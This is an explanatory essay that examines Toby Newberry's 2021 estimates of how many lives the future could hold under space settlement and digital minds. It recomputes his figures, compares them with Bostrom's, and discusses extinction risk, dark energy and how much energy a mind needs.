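# Toby Newberry's estimates of future lives from space settlement and digital minds

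## What Newberry set out to estimate, and how the calculation works

Toby Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021) is a technical report that estimates how many people could live in the future. It considers scenarios in which humanity stays on Earth or settles the Solar System, the Milky Way or the part of the universe that a spacecraft leaving now could ever reach. It also considers people who run on computers instead of in biological bodies. The estimates range from about 10^13 to about 10^54 lives, depending on the scenario. They matter to longtermism, the view in moral philosophy that we should be particularly concerned with how the far future goes, because the more people the future could hold, the more is at stake in whether humanity survives.

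The Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford published Newberry's report on future lives in May 2021 as technical report T2-2021. Its companion, T1-2021, was Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021), on the search for asteroids and comets that might hit the Earth. Newberry worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, another Oxford research centre. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) proposed that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right should act as an imaginary parliament would decide, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it.

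In a footnote, Newberry calls the report a working draft that "likely contains errors". No corrected version seems to have followed. The copy in the supplementary materials on the website for *What We Owe The Future*, William MacAskill's 2022 book on longtermism, has the same opening and two headline figures, and the Global Priorities Institute still lists the work as a 2021 technical report.

Newberry has two aims, and each produces a headline figure. The first is to give a robust defence of the claim that the future is vast in expectation. For this he assumes that humanity never leaves Earth, and he still estimates that the future holds at least 100 trillion (10^14) lives. The second is to give what he calls an earnest but more speculative estimate of the true size of the future, including space settlement and digital people. That estimate is about 10^30 lives, but he does not state the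 credences behind it.

### The unit of count

Newberry counts "human-life-equivalents", or "lives" for short. A life is one future being who matters morally about as much as one human, whatever its species or material. He needs this unit because his scenarios last for millions, billions or trillions of years, during which evolution or some other transformation could replace *Homo sapiens*. A count of biological humans might then be zero even if our descendants filled the galaxy. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), the best-known argument to use Newberry's numbers, similarly applies the word "human" to any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones.

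Newberry assumes that a "life" will remain a meaningful unit over cosmological timescales, and he leaves most questions about which kinds of post-human beings are plausible outside his scope. His estimates depend heavily on that assumption. *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how many lives the universe could support. One reader there objects to putting any number on it, because digital beings might be nearly immortal and easy to copy, and a future society might resemble a swarm in which the individual is not the main bearer of value. It is hard to say how many human lives such a swarm would be worth. Long-lived minds are easier to count, but only by convention. Newberry measures population century by century, so a single mind that ran for a million years would count as 10,000 lives.

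### Duration, carrying capacity and credence

For each scenario Newberry estimates how long civilisation lasts and how many lives its resources can support per century. He then multiplies:

lives in a scenario = duration (in centuries) × carrying capacity (lives per century)

To combine the scenarios, one weights each by one's credence in it, meaning the probability one assigns to it, and adds up:

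expected number of lives = sum over scenarios of (credence × lives in the scenario)

Suppose someone assigns a 90% probability to a future with 1,000 lives and 10% to one with 1,000,000. The expected number of lives is the probability-weighted average, 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,900. This is not a forecast, since neither future contains 100,900 lives and the likelier one contains about a hundredth of that. The median, or midpoint of the probability distribution, is 1,000. Greaves and MacAskill stress that their argument needs the expected number, because they rank actions by expected value.

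Newberry takes two shortcuts in the multiplication. First, he treats a steady population of 11 billion as 11 billion lives per century, which is exact only if every life lasts a hundred years. At the life expectancy of 73 years that MacAskill uses in the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, the same population would amount to about 15 billion lives per century, so this shortcut undercounts a little. Second, he multiplies an average duration by an average carrying capacity. The product of two averages equals the average of the products only when the quantities are uncorrelated. If longer-lasting civilisations also tend to be more populous, the true expected number is higher than his method gives.

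### The Earth-bound baseline

Newberry assumes that the population of an Earth-bound future stays at roughly 11 billion, the United Nations projection for 2100. He considers this conservative. Published estimates of how many people the planet can sustain go as low as two billion, but almost all exceed four billion and some reach hundreds or thousands of billions.

*Health forecasting*, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, projects a smaller world population, peaking at 9.73 billion in 2064 and falling to 8.79 billion by 2100, but the difference is small by the standards of this calculation. A more serious doubt is whether populations will grow as large as their resources allow. According to a forum post, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody can assume they will, because fertility has dropped below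 replacement as countries have grown richer since the industrial revolution. A world population that settled at one billion would lower Newberry's baseline by one order of magnitude, and a population that kept shrinking would lower it much further.

Newberry bases the duration on evidence about natural extinction. He starts from a 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who reasoned from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million if the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 per year, and about one in ten if it were 1 in 87,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000, and a constant risk at that rate implies a further 87,000 years on average. The fossil record suggests a longer duration, since mammal species typically last 1 to 10 million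 years and hominins, the group that includes our extinct relatives, about 970,000. Newberry settles on 1 million years, a figure he takes from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020).

A million years is 10^4 centuries, and 11 billion × 10^4 is 1.1 × 10^14, or 110 trillion lives. About 100 billion people have lived so far by the estimate Newberry uses (MacAskill's notes have a newer one of 117 billion), so the baseline is roughly a thousand times the whole human past. Newberry also tabulates the results of other choices of duration, with population rounded to 10^10:

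| Evidence for duration | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of *Homo sapiens* | 10^3 | 10^10 | 10^13 |
| Lifespans of hominin species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Lifespans of mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Frequency of mass extinctions | 10^6 | 10^10 | 10^16 |

The top row is a tenth of the "at least 100 trillion" in Newberry's text, and with IHME's population for 2100 the million-year baseline would be 88 trillion. The claim is better read as an order of magnitude than as a strict minimum. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney call a higher figure, 10^16, a typical lower-end estimate. This equals the bottom row.

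All these durations leave out the danger that humanity destroys itself. Newberry acknowledges this, citing Ord's estimate of a 17% chance of existential catastrophe over the next century and a median forecast of 1% for extinction by 2100 on the forecasting site Metaculus. He replies that his starting estimate of a million years could be too low by much more than it could be too high. Human-made risk can remove at most those million years, whereas a civilisation that learned to protect itself might last hundreds of millions of years on Earth, perhaps until the biosphere ends in about a billion years.

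If a 17% risk recurred every century, humanity could expect to last only about six more centuries. At 11 billion lives per century, that comes to some 65 billion, fewer than have already lived. But a credence of just one in a thousand that humanity survives for a billion years adds a million years to its expected lifespan, which is the whole of Newberry's baseline. So his robust claim requires a credence of about 0.1% that the risk eventually falls to a very low level and stays there, and that the population holds up in the meantime, even if humanity will probably not last a million years, or even a thousand. I think most people would grant that much, but it means the estimate can depend on an unlikely long future even in the cautious, Earth-bound case.

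### The model that readers fill in

Newberry linked the report to a model in which readers can substitute their own credences for his. The model is on Guesstimate, a website for spreadsheets whose cells can hold ranges instead of single numbers. It uses the Monte Carlo method, which replaces exact algebra with random sampling. To multiply two uncertain quantities, Guesstimate draws 5,000 values for each, multiplies them pair by pair and treats the products as the distribution of possible answers. The average of those products approximates the expected value.

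Readers enter a credence for each of four scenarios: Earth, the Solar System, the Milky Way and the affectable universe (everything that could ever be reached by leaving Earth now at up to the speed of light). Newberry wants these credences to sum to 1, but he also notes that settling a larger region more or less entails settling the smaller ones. Both can hold only if each credence is about how far expansion finally gets, so the Solar System entry means "the Solar System and no further".

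He handles digital people as a multiplier on every scenario and not as a fifth scenario, on the assumption that their arrival is more or less independent of how far humanity spreads. Readers choose the fraction *f* of future resources that will support digital people, and the number *e* of digital lives that can run on the resources of one biological life. If a scenario would otherwise hold *B* biological lives, the total becomes

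*B* × (1 − *f*) + *B* × *f* × *e*

With *f* at 1% and *e* at 1,000, every 100 biological lives turn into 99 biological and 1,000 digital ones.

Guesstimate is still online. In June 2026, QURI, the small nonprofit behind it, announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that it would stop developing new software but keep the site running, with enough money for at least four years of basic maintenance. It is unconfirmed whether Newberry's model still opens there. The arithmetic is simple enough to rebuild on paper, except for the exact ranges he entered.

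### Possible lives and expected lives

Newberry writes that nobody before him had seriously tried to estimate the expected number of future lives. However, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had already given two well-known figures, at least 10^35 human lives over the whole future and at least 10^58 if minds can run on computers.

The smaller number is easy to reconstruct. In the passage on LessWrong, Bostrom assumes that one star in ten has a planet that is or could become habitable, and that each such planet is home to a billion people for a billion years, with each person living for a century. Pablo (2022), in an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Bostrom's count of reachable stars as 10^18 to 10^20. At the top of that range, 10^20 stars × 0.1 × 10^9 people × 10^7 centuries gives 10^35 lives.

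Newberry's main objection to treating Bostrom's calculation as a precedent is that it estimates how many people *could* exist, not how many *will* exist in expectation. The expected number also depends on how likely settlement is. Two people can agree that 10^35 lives are possible, but if one gives settlement on Bostrom's scale a 10% chance and the other gives it one chance in a trillion, the first expects 10^34 lives from it and the second 10^23. Our World in Data's *The future is vast* (2022) also estimates possible lives, and says explicitly that it does not aim to predict how many people will ever live.

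Newberry adds that Bostrom's inputs are extremely conservative. He describes Bostrom as assuming a billion lives per century for each star system, less than almost any estimate of what Earth alone can support. The assumption is actually ten times more cautious, because Bostrom's calculation leaves nine in ten stars uninhabited, which brings the average down to 100 million. Bostrom himself notes in the same passage that denser settlement and artificial habitats in space would add many orders of magnitude. A low estimate suits his purpose of showing that at least that many lives are possible, but it is a poor input for an average over everything that might happen.

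The contrast with Bostrom is less sharp than Newberry suggests, because Newberry's settlement figures are also conditional. For the Solar System, he assumes that humanity fills it to its carrying capacity, so the result is the expected number of lives only for a reader who is certain that this will happen.

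## Settling the Solar System, the Milky Way and the reachable universe

Newberry estimates how many biological people would live in each region beyond Earth if humanity filled it. He first argues that these scenarios deserve more than negligible credence, noting, for example, that no known law of physics rules out filling the Solar System and that the Voyager probes have already left it. He then multiplies duration by carrying capacity, as he does for the Earth-bound baseline. Several of his figures do not follow from his own inputs, and the largest error makes his Milky Way total about five orders of magnitude too low.

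### The Solar System

Newberry treats energy as the limit on population. He sets aside the land area of Mars and Venus because settlers would do better to build habitats in open space, where construction takes less energy and there is no weather. The Sun's total output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the Earth's share supports 11 billion people, the whole output supports

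11 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^9 ≈ 2 × 10^19 lives per century

This is a cautious use of the energy. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) estimates that the Earth intercepts 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or about 18 million watts for each of 11 billion people. Humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, roughly 1,500 per person. Matter is a tighter constraint. Divided among 2 × 10^19 people, the mass of Mercury would provide about 16 tonnes each and the mass of the Earth about 300 tonnes, which would have to cover a home, its shielding and everything in it. Newberry does not check whether materials would run out before energy does.

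He puts the duration between one million years, his figure for an Earth-bound humanity, and five billion years, which is how long the Sun will keep shining much as it does now. He treats every value in that range as equally likely, so the average is the midpoint, 2.5 billion years or 2.5 × 10^7 centuries. Multiplying this by the number of lives per century gives 5 × 10^26 lives, which he rounds to 10^27.

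Few natural disasters could kill people throughout the Solar System. Newberry considers gamma-ray bursts, nearby supernovae and vacuum collapse, and concludes that none matters much. Vacuum collapse could happen if empty space is not in its lowest energy state. A bubble of lower-energy space could then form, grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its way. Newberry cites Tegmark and Bostrom for an upper limit on the risk of 1 in 10 million per century, and Buttazzo and colleagues for a best guess of 1 in 10^600 per year. The effect is negligible at the best guess, as he says, but at the upper limit the average wait for a collapse would be a billion years, which would reduce his expected duration from 2.5 billion years to about 0.8 billion.

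### The Milky Way

Newberry's range for the Milky Way runs from the 2.5 billion years he has just derived to the end of the stelliferous era, the period in which stars still form and shine, which he places ten trillion years from now. He halves the midpoint of five trillion years because he gives at least a 50% chance that vacuum collapse is impossible or would happen only after that era ends. He in effect counts zero years for the remaining cases, which is reasonable because even a billion years is tiny next to five trillion. The result is 2.5 trillion years, or 2.5 × 10^10 centuries.

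For carrying capacity, Newberry multiplies the Solar System's figure by the number of stars in the galaxy, which he puts at 100 to 400 billion. At the low end that is

2 × 10^19 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^30 lives per century

but he writes 10^25, both in his text and in his table. He gives no reason for the missing factor of 200,000, and it is almost certainly an arithmetic slip, because his capacities for digital people, which depend on the same starlight, do grow by the full 10^11. Ord's figures allow a separate check. He puts the light output of the Milky Way at 4 × 10^37 watts, and at 18 million watts per person that again supports about 2 × 10^30 people. The check also answers a worry that Newberry raises himself, that most stars are unlike the Sun, at least for the galaxy as it shines today.

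The corrected total is 5 × 10^40 lives, or about 10^41. Newberry gives 10^35 in the text and 10^36 in the table, where he enters the duration as 10^11 centuries.

### The affectable universe

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so most of the galaxies we can see are already out of reach. Ord calculates the limit under the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM. In that model dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space, drives the acceleration and never thins out. Cosmologists track the expansion with a scale factor *a*(*t*), which is 1 today and will eventually double every 12 billion years. If one measures distances by where galaxies are now, light covers only 1/*a*(*t*) light years per year, so it makes less and less headway as *a*(*t*) grows. The total distance it can still cover is finite:

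*c* ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*), from now to infinity, ≈ 16.5 billion light years

Ord reaches the same number by subtraction. Light released at the Big Bang could travel 62.9 billion light years in all and has already travelled 46.4 billion, which leaves 16.5 billion. A sphere of that radius holds about 20 billion galaxies. A delay of 50 million years would shrink its volume by only about 1%, but in about 150 billion years nothing will be able to leave the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity holds together with ours.

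Newberry's range for the number of galaxies humanity might settle in this scenario runs from the Local Group, which he puts at around 80 galaxies, to 20 billion. A uniform distribution over this range has an average of 10 billion, but he gives 4 billion, and later 8 billion when he turns to digital people. He correctly notes in a footnote that a uniform distribution over travel speed would halve the average. The number of reachable galaxies grows with the cube of speed, the cube of a fraction drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages a quarter, and a quarter of 20 billion is 5 billion.

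He also says he reuses the Milky Way's duration, but he gives it as 50 trillion years instead of 2.5 trillion. This is why the estimate is 10^46 lives in his text and 10^45 in his table.

| | Newberry's text | Newberry's table | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solar System** | | | |
| Duration (centuries) | 2.5 × 10^7 | 10^8 | 2.5 × 10^7 |
| Lives per century | 2 × 10^19 | 10^19 | 2 × 10^19 |
| Total lives | 10^27 | 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |
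| **Milky Way** | | | |
| Duration (centuries) | 2.5 × 10^10 | 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
| Lives per century | 10^25 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^30 |
| Total lives | 10^35 | 10^36 | 5 × 10^40 |
| **Affectable universe** | | | |
| Galaxies settled | 4 or 8 billion | 10^3 to 10^10 | 10^10 |
| Duration (centuries) | 5 × 10^11 | 10^10 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
| Lives per century | 10^35 | 10^35 | 2 × 10^40 |
| Total lives | 10^46 | 10^45 | 5 × 10^50 |

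Using Newberry's 4 billion galaxies would lower the last total to 2 × 10^50, and assuming 400 billion stars per galaxy would raise it to 2 × 10^51. These totals all assume that the average galaxy is as bright as the Milky Way, which overstates its brightness. Ord estimates that the whole affectable universe, with its 20 billion galaxies, has a power output of 4 × 10^46 watts, only a billion times that of the Milky Way. Using his figure, the total is about 3 × 10^49.

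### Travelling between galaxies

Nobody has sent anything to another galaxy. To show that it is possible, Newberry relies on Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, who design a complete settlement project from technologies that they consider compatible with known physics. Automated machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and turn half of it into a swarm of thin mirrors around the Sun. The captured sunlight powers fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, which fire probes straight at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that lands on an asteroid or planet, builds copies of itself and sends them on to other stars. Almost all the rest of the probe is rocket and fuel for slowing down on arrival, so the type of rocket determines the speed:

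| Rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

With a 500-tonne replicator based on a 1980 design, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years of the swarm's output, which is still short on a cosmic scale.

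Newberry's figure of 4 billion galaxies may come from the antimatter row. If so, he assumes probes that travel at nearly the speed of light, and with fission rockets the figure would be about 35 times smaller. Ord explains that speed matters so much because a craft at half the speed of light can reach half as far, and so an eighth as many galaxies. The expansion of space also slows a coasting craft, which can halve the distance again.

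The design shows that the energy requirement can be met, but the 30-gram replicator is an extrapolation from acorns and bacteria. The replicator is also a machine, while Newberry's figure at this stage is for biological people. The replicators would have to produce those people on arrival because, as Ord notes, a journey of millions of years would be particularly hard for biological humans.

If intergalactic settlement is this easy, it is puzzling that nobody else seems to have done it. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculates how self-replicating probes would spread between galaxies in an expanding universe. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) summarises the result: at a tenth of the speed of light, probes launched from one galaxy in 240,000 would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that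 the explanation matters for our own prospects. The apparent absence of other civilisations is no bad sign for us if intelligent life hardly ever evolves, but if civilisations usually destroy themselves before they spread, all the larger settlement scenarios are less likely.

### If dark energy is changing

Ord warns that his limits depend on dark energy being constant, and evidence has grown since 2025 that it may not be. The main source is DESI, a survey that maps tens of millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. According to the paper *ΛCDM* (2025), DESI's distances combined with other data favour changing dark energy at 3 to 4 sigma. (At 3 sigma, chance alone would produce a discrepancy this large about once in 370 tries.) Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports further evidence from exploding stars, and Quanta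 Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model of cosmology. However, Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) mentions a 2026 result that moved part of the evidence back towards a constant. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, found leading cosmologists divided. Catherine Heymans is "very convinced" by the DESI result, but George Efstathiou thinks the team has misinterpreted its data.

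If dark energy changes over time, Newberry's figures could move in either direction. Ord sorts the possibilities by *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. If *w* is between −1 and −1/3, the reachable region stays finite, much as in his calculation. Above −1/3, the expansion stops accelerating, and a traveller with enough time could reach any number of galaxies. Below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

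In the formula that cosmologists usually fit to the DESI data, *w* rises to large positive values in the future, which would remove the horizon. I give this little weight, because the formula makes *w* change linearly with the scale factor, so any present trend continues without limit. *ΛCDM* itself calls the behaviour surprising.

*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) describes three possible futures, in which dark energy recovers, fades almost to nothing, or turns negative and makes the universe collapse. In *The Lifespan of our Universe*, Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) fit a model that ends in collapse and get a total lifespan of 33 billion years, with about 19 billion remaining. That would cut Newberry's 2.5 trillion years by a factor of at least 130 and limit the Milky Way to about 4 × 10^38 lives. The Solar System estimate would not change, because the Sun would die before the collapse.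 Nobody seems to have recalculated Ord's 16.5 billion light years for changing dark energy.

### How long a settled civilisation would last

Even if dark energy is constant, it is uncertain when the stelliferous era will end. Adams and Laughlin (1996), in *A Dying Universe*, estimate this from the gas that galaxies have left. At present rates, a typical disk galaxy would use up its gas in 5 to 15 billion years. Star formation slows as the gas thins, which extends this to 120 to 350 billion years, and dying stars return some gas to space. Allowing for these and other effects, they expect normal star formation to end between 10^12 and 10^14 years from now. Newberry's ten trillion (10^13) is the logarithmic midpoint of that range, so the true figure could be ten times lower or higher. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* calls the length of the era "still very, very uncertain".

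The smallest stars last about as long as star formation does, but they are faint. Adams and Laughlin expect the galaxy to be about as bright as 10^10 Suns a trillion years from now, a tenth of the output Ord gives for today. Newberry holds capacity constant, so on this count his method overstates the Milky Way total by about an order of magnitude. He also leaves out every source of energy except starlight. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7%, so a civilisation that learned to use black holes could more than make up for the lost starlight.

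Newberry's uniform distributions put half the probability in the top half of each range. A log-uniform distribution, which gives every order of magnitude the same probability, seems more natural for such wide ranges, but it would lower the average durations only about fourfold, because the longest futures would still account for most of the average. The average of a log-uniform distribution between *a* and *b* is (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*), which gives about 590 million years instead of 2.5 billion for the Solar System and, after halving, about 0.6 trillion years instead of 2.5 trillion for the Milky Way. The average number of galaxies settled would fall about tenfold, to one billion.

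Thorstad's objection about cumulative risk is much more serious. Even a small risk compounds over millions of centuries. If the risk of extinction is constant, surviving for an average of 2.5 trillion years requires an annual risk of 4 × 10^-13, or one in 25 billion per century. Ord's estimate of 17% for this century is about four billion times higher. Newberry's durations apply only if humanity settles the galaxy, so much of today's risk should instead lower the probability that it ever does. But even a risk of one in a million per century after settlement would reduce the civilisation's average lifespan to 100 million years and the Milky Way total from 5 × 10^40 to 2 × 10^36.

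The usual reply is that spreading out makes a civilisation safer. Ord compares such a civilisation to a species, which outlives its individual members, and adds that once galaxy groups are isolated, a disaster in one cannot reach another. However, this does more to prolong the survival of the last outpost than to increase the total number of lives. If each group faces the same constant risk of extinction and cannot be resettled, the expected number of lives is the same whether the groups die out separately or all at once. Resettlement can raise that number. It can continue within a group, but between groups it stops after about 150 billion years, when 94% of Newberry's 2.5 trillion years remain.

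For the Earth-bound case, Newberry replies that a small chance of lasting safety can dominate the average. This reply carries over better to space settlement. Someone with a 1% credence that the risk falls almost to zero after settlement gets an expected 50 billion years from that possibility alone, only 50 times less than Newberry's figure. So the disagreement is about whether 1% is reasonable. Thorstad doubts that the arguments for such a fall in risk justify much confidence in it, and a credence of one in a trillion would reduce the estimate to almost nothing.

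### Whether people would fill the space

Thorstad's doubt about whether populations will grow as large as their resources allow applies more strongly in space than on Earth. A population of 11 billion would have to grow by a factor of two billion to fill the Solar System. If each star system in the Milky Way held only 11 billion people, the galaxy's total would be about 3 × 10^31 lives, nine orders of magnitude below the recomputed figure. Apart from extreme views about extinction risk, no other assumption about the Milky Way examined here changes the total as much.

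At 1% growth a year the Solar System would be full in about 2,100 years, and Newberry notes that even hundreds of thousands of years would be short compared with the durations he assumes. His estimates therefore depend more on whether the population keeps growing after people become rich than on how long the growth takes. One reply is that growth need not continue everywhere, because any group that keeps having large families will eventually make up most of the population. Armstrong and Sandberg's energy figures suggest that a civilisation that used nearly all its energy on amusement could still launch the probes with what was left over, so a determined minority might be enough to settle other stars. But that minority might prefer to have a few billion people around each star, each with far more energy and space, rather than 2 × 10^19.

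## Digital people and the energy needed to run them

Newberry's settlement figures cover only biological people, who need food, air and somewhere to live. A digital person, a being with moral standing that runs on a computer, needs only hardware and electricity. Newberry estimates that each region could support at least ten thousand times as many digital people as biological ones, which raises his largest total to 10^54 lives. This assumes that a computer could run a person on as little power as a brain uses, and that somebody would want to run so many of them.

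### Twenty watts per mind

Newberry supposes that computers could turn energy into conscious life about as efficiently as the human brain, which uses roughly 20 watts. He sets aside 1% of the available starlight for digital people and divides it by 20 watts. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so for the Solar System

0.01 × 3.8 × 10^26 W ÷ 20 W ≈ 2 × 10^23 lives per century

A life here means a hundred years of experience, which takes about 63 billion joules at human speed and 20 watts. Running people faster would not change the total if each step of computation used the same energy, because someone who thought a thousand times faster would use a thousand times the power for a thousandth of the time.

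Newberry multiplies the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars in the Milky Way, and then by 8 billion galaxies for the affectable universe:

| | Digital lives per century | Duration (centuries) | Total digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^4 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^23 | 10^7 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^34 | 10^11 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe | 10^44 | 10^10 | 10^54 |

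Newberry multiplies each row correctly but rounds the durations inconsistently. For the Solar System, he rounds 2.5 × 10^7 centuries down to 10^7 for digital people but up to 10^8 for biological people. With his unrounded durations, the last three totals become 5 × 10^30, 5 × 10^44 and 4 × 10^54.

Newberry's estimate of the Earth's capacity contains a slip. The main text gives the sunlight at the Earth's surface as 1,730 terawatts (trillion watts) and says that 1% of it would support 140 trillion lives. At 20 watts each, 1% of 1,730 terawatts would support only about 870 billion. In a footnote, he instead divides 1% of 170,000 terawatts by 12 watts, which does give 140 trillion. So the 1,730 terawatts in the text are already the 1%, and he has switched to a lower figure for the brain. Either brain figure is defensible, since *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026) puts the brain's consumption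 at 10 to 20 watts. Using 20 watts throughout gives about 87 trillion lives, or perhaps half that counting only the sunlight that gets through the atmosphere. The total for Earth stays close to 10^18.

### How many digital lives replace one biological life

Newberry's tables imply that digital people would outnumber biological people by 10^4 to one on Earth and in the Solar System, but by 10^9 to one in the Milky Way and the affectable universe. The ratio jumps because his figure for the Milky Way's biological capacity is about 200,000 times too low. The jump has no physical basis, since both kinds of people would get their energy from the same starlight. Correcting the figure makes the ratio about 10^4 to one at all four scales.

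The correct efficiency to enter for digital people in Newberry's model is their advantage per watt over biological people, which is about 10^6, not 10^4. The 10^4 figure compares digital people on 1% of the starlight with biological people on all of it. A reader who entered both 1% and 10^4 would apply the 1% twice and get a hundred times fewer digital people than Newberry's table shows.

Most of that millionfold advantage comes from Newberry's generous energy allowance for biological people. Each gets about 18 million watts, the sunlight Earth now receives per person, while a digital person gets only what a brain consumes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts humanity's current energy use at about 20 trillion watts, or roughly 2,500 per person, which is somewhat more than Ord's figure implies. If settlers in space lived on 2,500 watts each, a digital person would be only about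 125 times as efficient, or somewhat more after counting the light needed to grow food. Newberry's totals for biological people would then be up to 7,000 times higher.

### Bostrom's count of operations

Bostrom's figure of 10^58 digital lives, from *Superintelligence*, comes from counting computer operations. He imagines a Dyson sphere, a swarm or shell of solar collectors that captures most of a star's light, powering computers that work close to the Landauer limit. This is the minimum energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

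*E* = *k* *T* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the limit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Sharma converts this to 3.5 × 10^20 irreversible bit operations per joule. A star like the Sun could then power about 10^47 operations per second, and Bostrom multiplies:

10^47 operations per second × 10^20 stars × 10^18 seconds = 10^85 operations

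He estimates that a typical star keeps its brightness for 10^18 seconds, or about 32 billion years. His digital people are whole brain emulations, which simulate a human brain in detail. He allows 10^18 operations per second for each, or about 10^27 operations for a hundred-year life. Dividing 10^85 operations by 10^27 gives 10^58 lives. *Superintelligence 8*, from an online reading group on the book, gives the same totals, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) repeat the 10^58 figure in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*.

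Bostrom considers his assumptions about computing conservative, and in some respects they are. The Landauer limit applies only to operations that erase information. Anders Sandberg explains in his blog post *Energetics of the brain and AI* that reversible computers can avoid it, although they still have to erase bits to correct errors. The limit also falls in proportion to temperature, so a computer at 3 kelvin could do a hundred times as much per joule as one at room temperature. But an ordinary irreversible computer at room temperature would need essentially perfect efficiency to reach 10^47 operations per second. Bostrom also treats each operation of the emulation as a single bit operation, whereas Sharma notes that one floating-point operation, the usual unit of computer arithmetic, involves many. If each took a thousand bit operations, the total would fall to 10^55.

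Bostrom's 10^18 operations per second take about 0.003 watts at the room-temperature limit, so his emulations use several thousand times less power than Newberry's digital people.

| | Bostrom | Newberry | Effect on Bostrom's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of starlight used | 100% | 1% | 100 times higher |
| Power per mind | 0.003 W | 20 W | 7,000 times higher |
| Stars | 10^20 | 8 × 10^20 | 8 times lower |
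| Duration (centuries) | 3 × 10^8 | 10^10 | 30 times lower |

Together these make Bostrom's total about 3,000 times higher. Rounding accounts for the rest of the apparent gap of 10^4, mainly because a century contains 3 × 10^9 seconds and Bostrom rounds the number of operations in a life down to 10^27.

Bostrom's duration is the more realistic of the two. To shine as brightly as the Sun for the trillion years in Newberry's table, a star would have to turn about 7% of its mass into light, but fusing hydrogen releases at most 0.7%. Stars that last for trillions of years are much dimmer. Newberry's estimate of 10^54 is therefore at least ten times too high for a civilisation that uses 1% of the starlight, unless it finds other sources of energy.

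Newberry also cites Bostrom's estimates of 10^35 biological lives and 10^58 digital ones as evidence that digital people can be far more resource-efficient. He adds that Bostrom did not intend the ratio of 10^23 as a scaling law. The ratio is also a poor guide to efficiency, because the biological estimate is for a scenario in which almost all the starlight goes unused. Bostrom estimates 10^43 lives if biological people live in large rotating habitats in space.

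### Whether 20 watts is enough

Today's computers would need far more than Newberry's 20 watts per mind. Sharma assumes that AI hardware in 2026 performs 10^12 floating-point operations per joule in practice, and that a brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 per second. At those rates, matching one brain takes 10,000 watts, 500 times Newberry's figure. Sharma's range for the brain is 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second, which gives 1,000 to 100,000 watts. *Embodied Neurocomputation* gives a figure of 10^18 operations per second, which would raise the requirement to a million watts.

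Even a digital person who needed a million watts would use less than the 18 million watts that Newberry allots to each biological person. At 10,000 watts each, 1% of the Sun's output would support 4 × 10^20 digital people, about twenty times his biological capacity for the whole Solar System. So if Sharma's estimate of how much computation a brain does is about right, Newberry's claim that digital people would greatly increase the total does not depend on better chips.

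That estimate is very uncertain. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, published estimates for emulating a human brain range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. In Sandberg's post, one standard neuron model takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond of activity, while a simpler one takes 13. He warns that calculating the energy from an assumed number of operations "will give you any answer you want".

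At the Landauer limit, 20 watts can power about 7 × 10^21 bit operations per second at room temperature. That is enough for the bottom seven orders of magnitude of the published range, but not for the top eight. An emulation that needed 10^30 operations per second would use about 3 billion watts, far more than it takes to feed a biological person.

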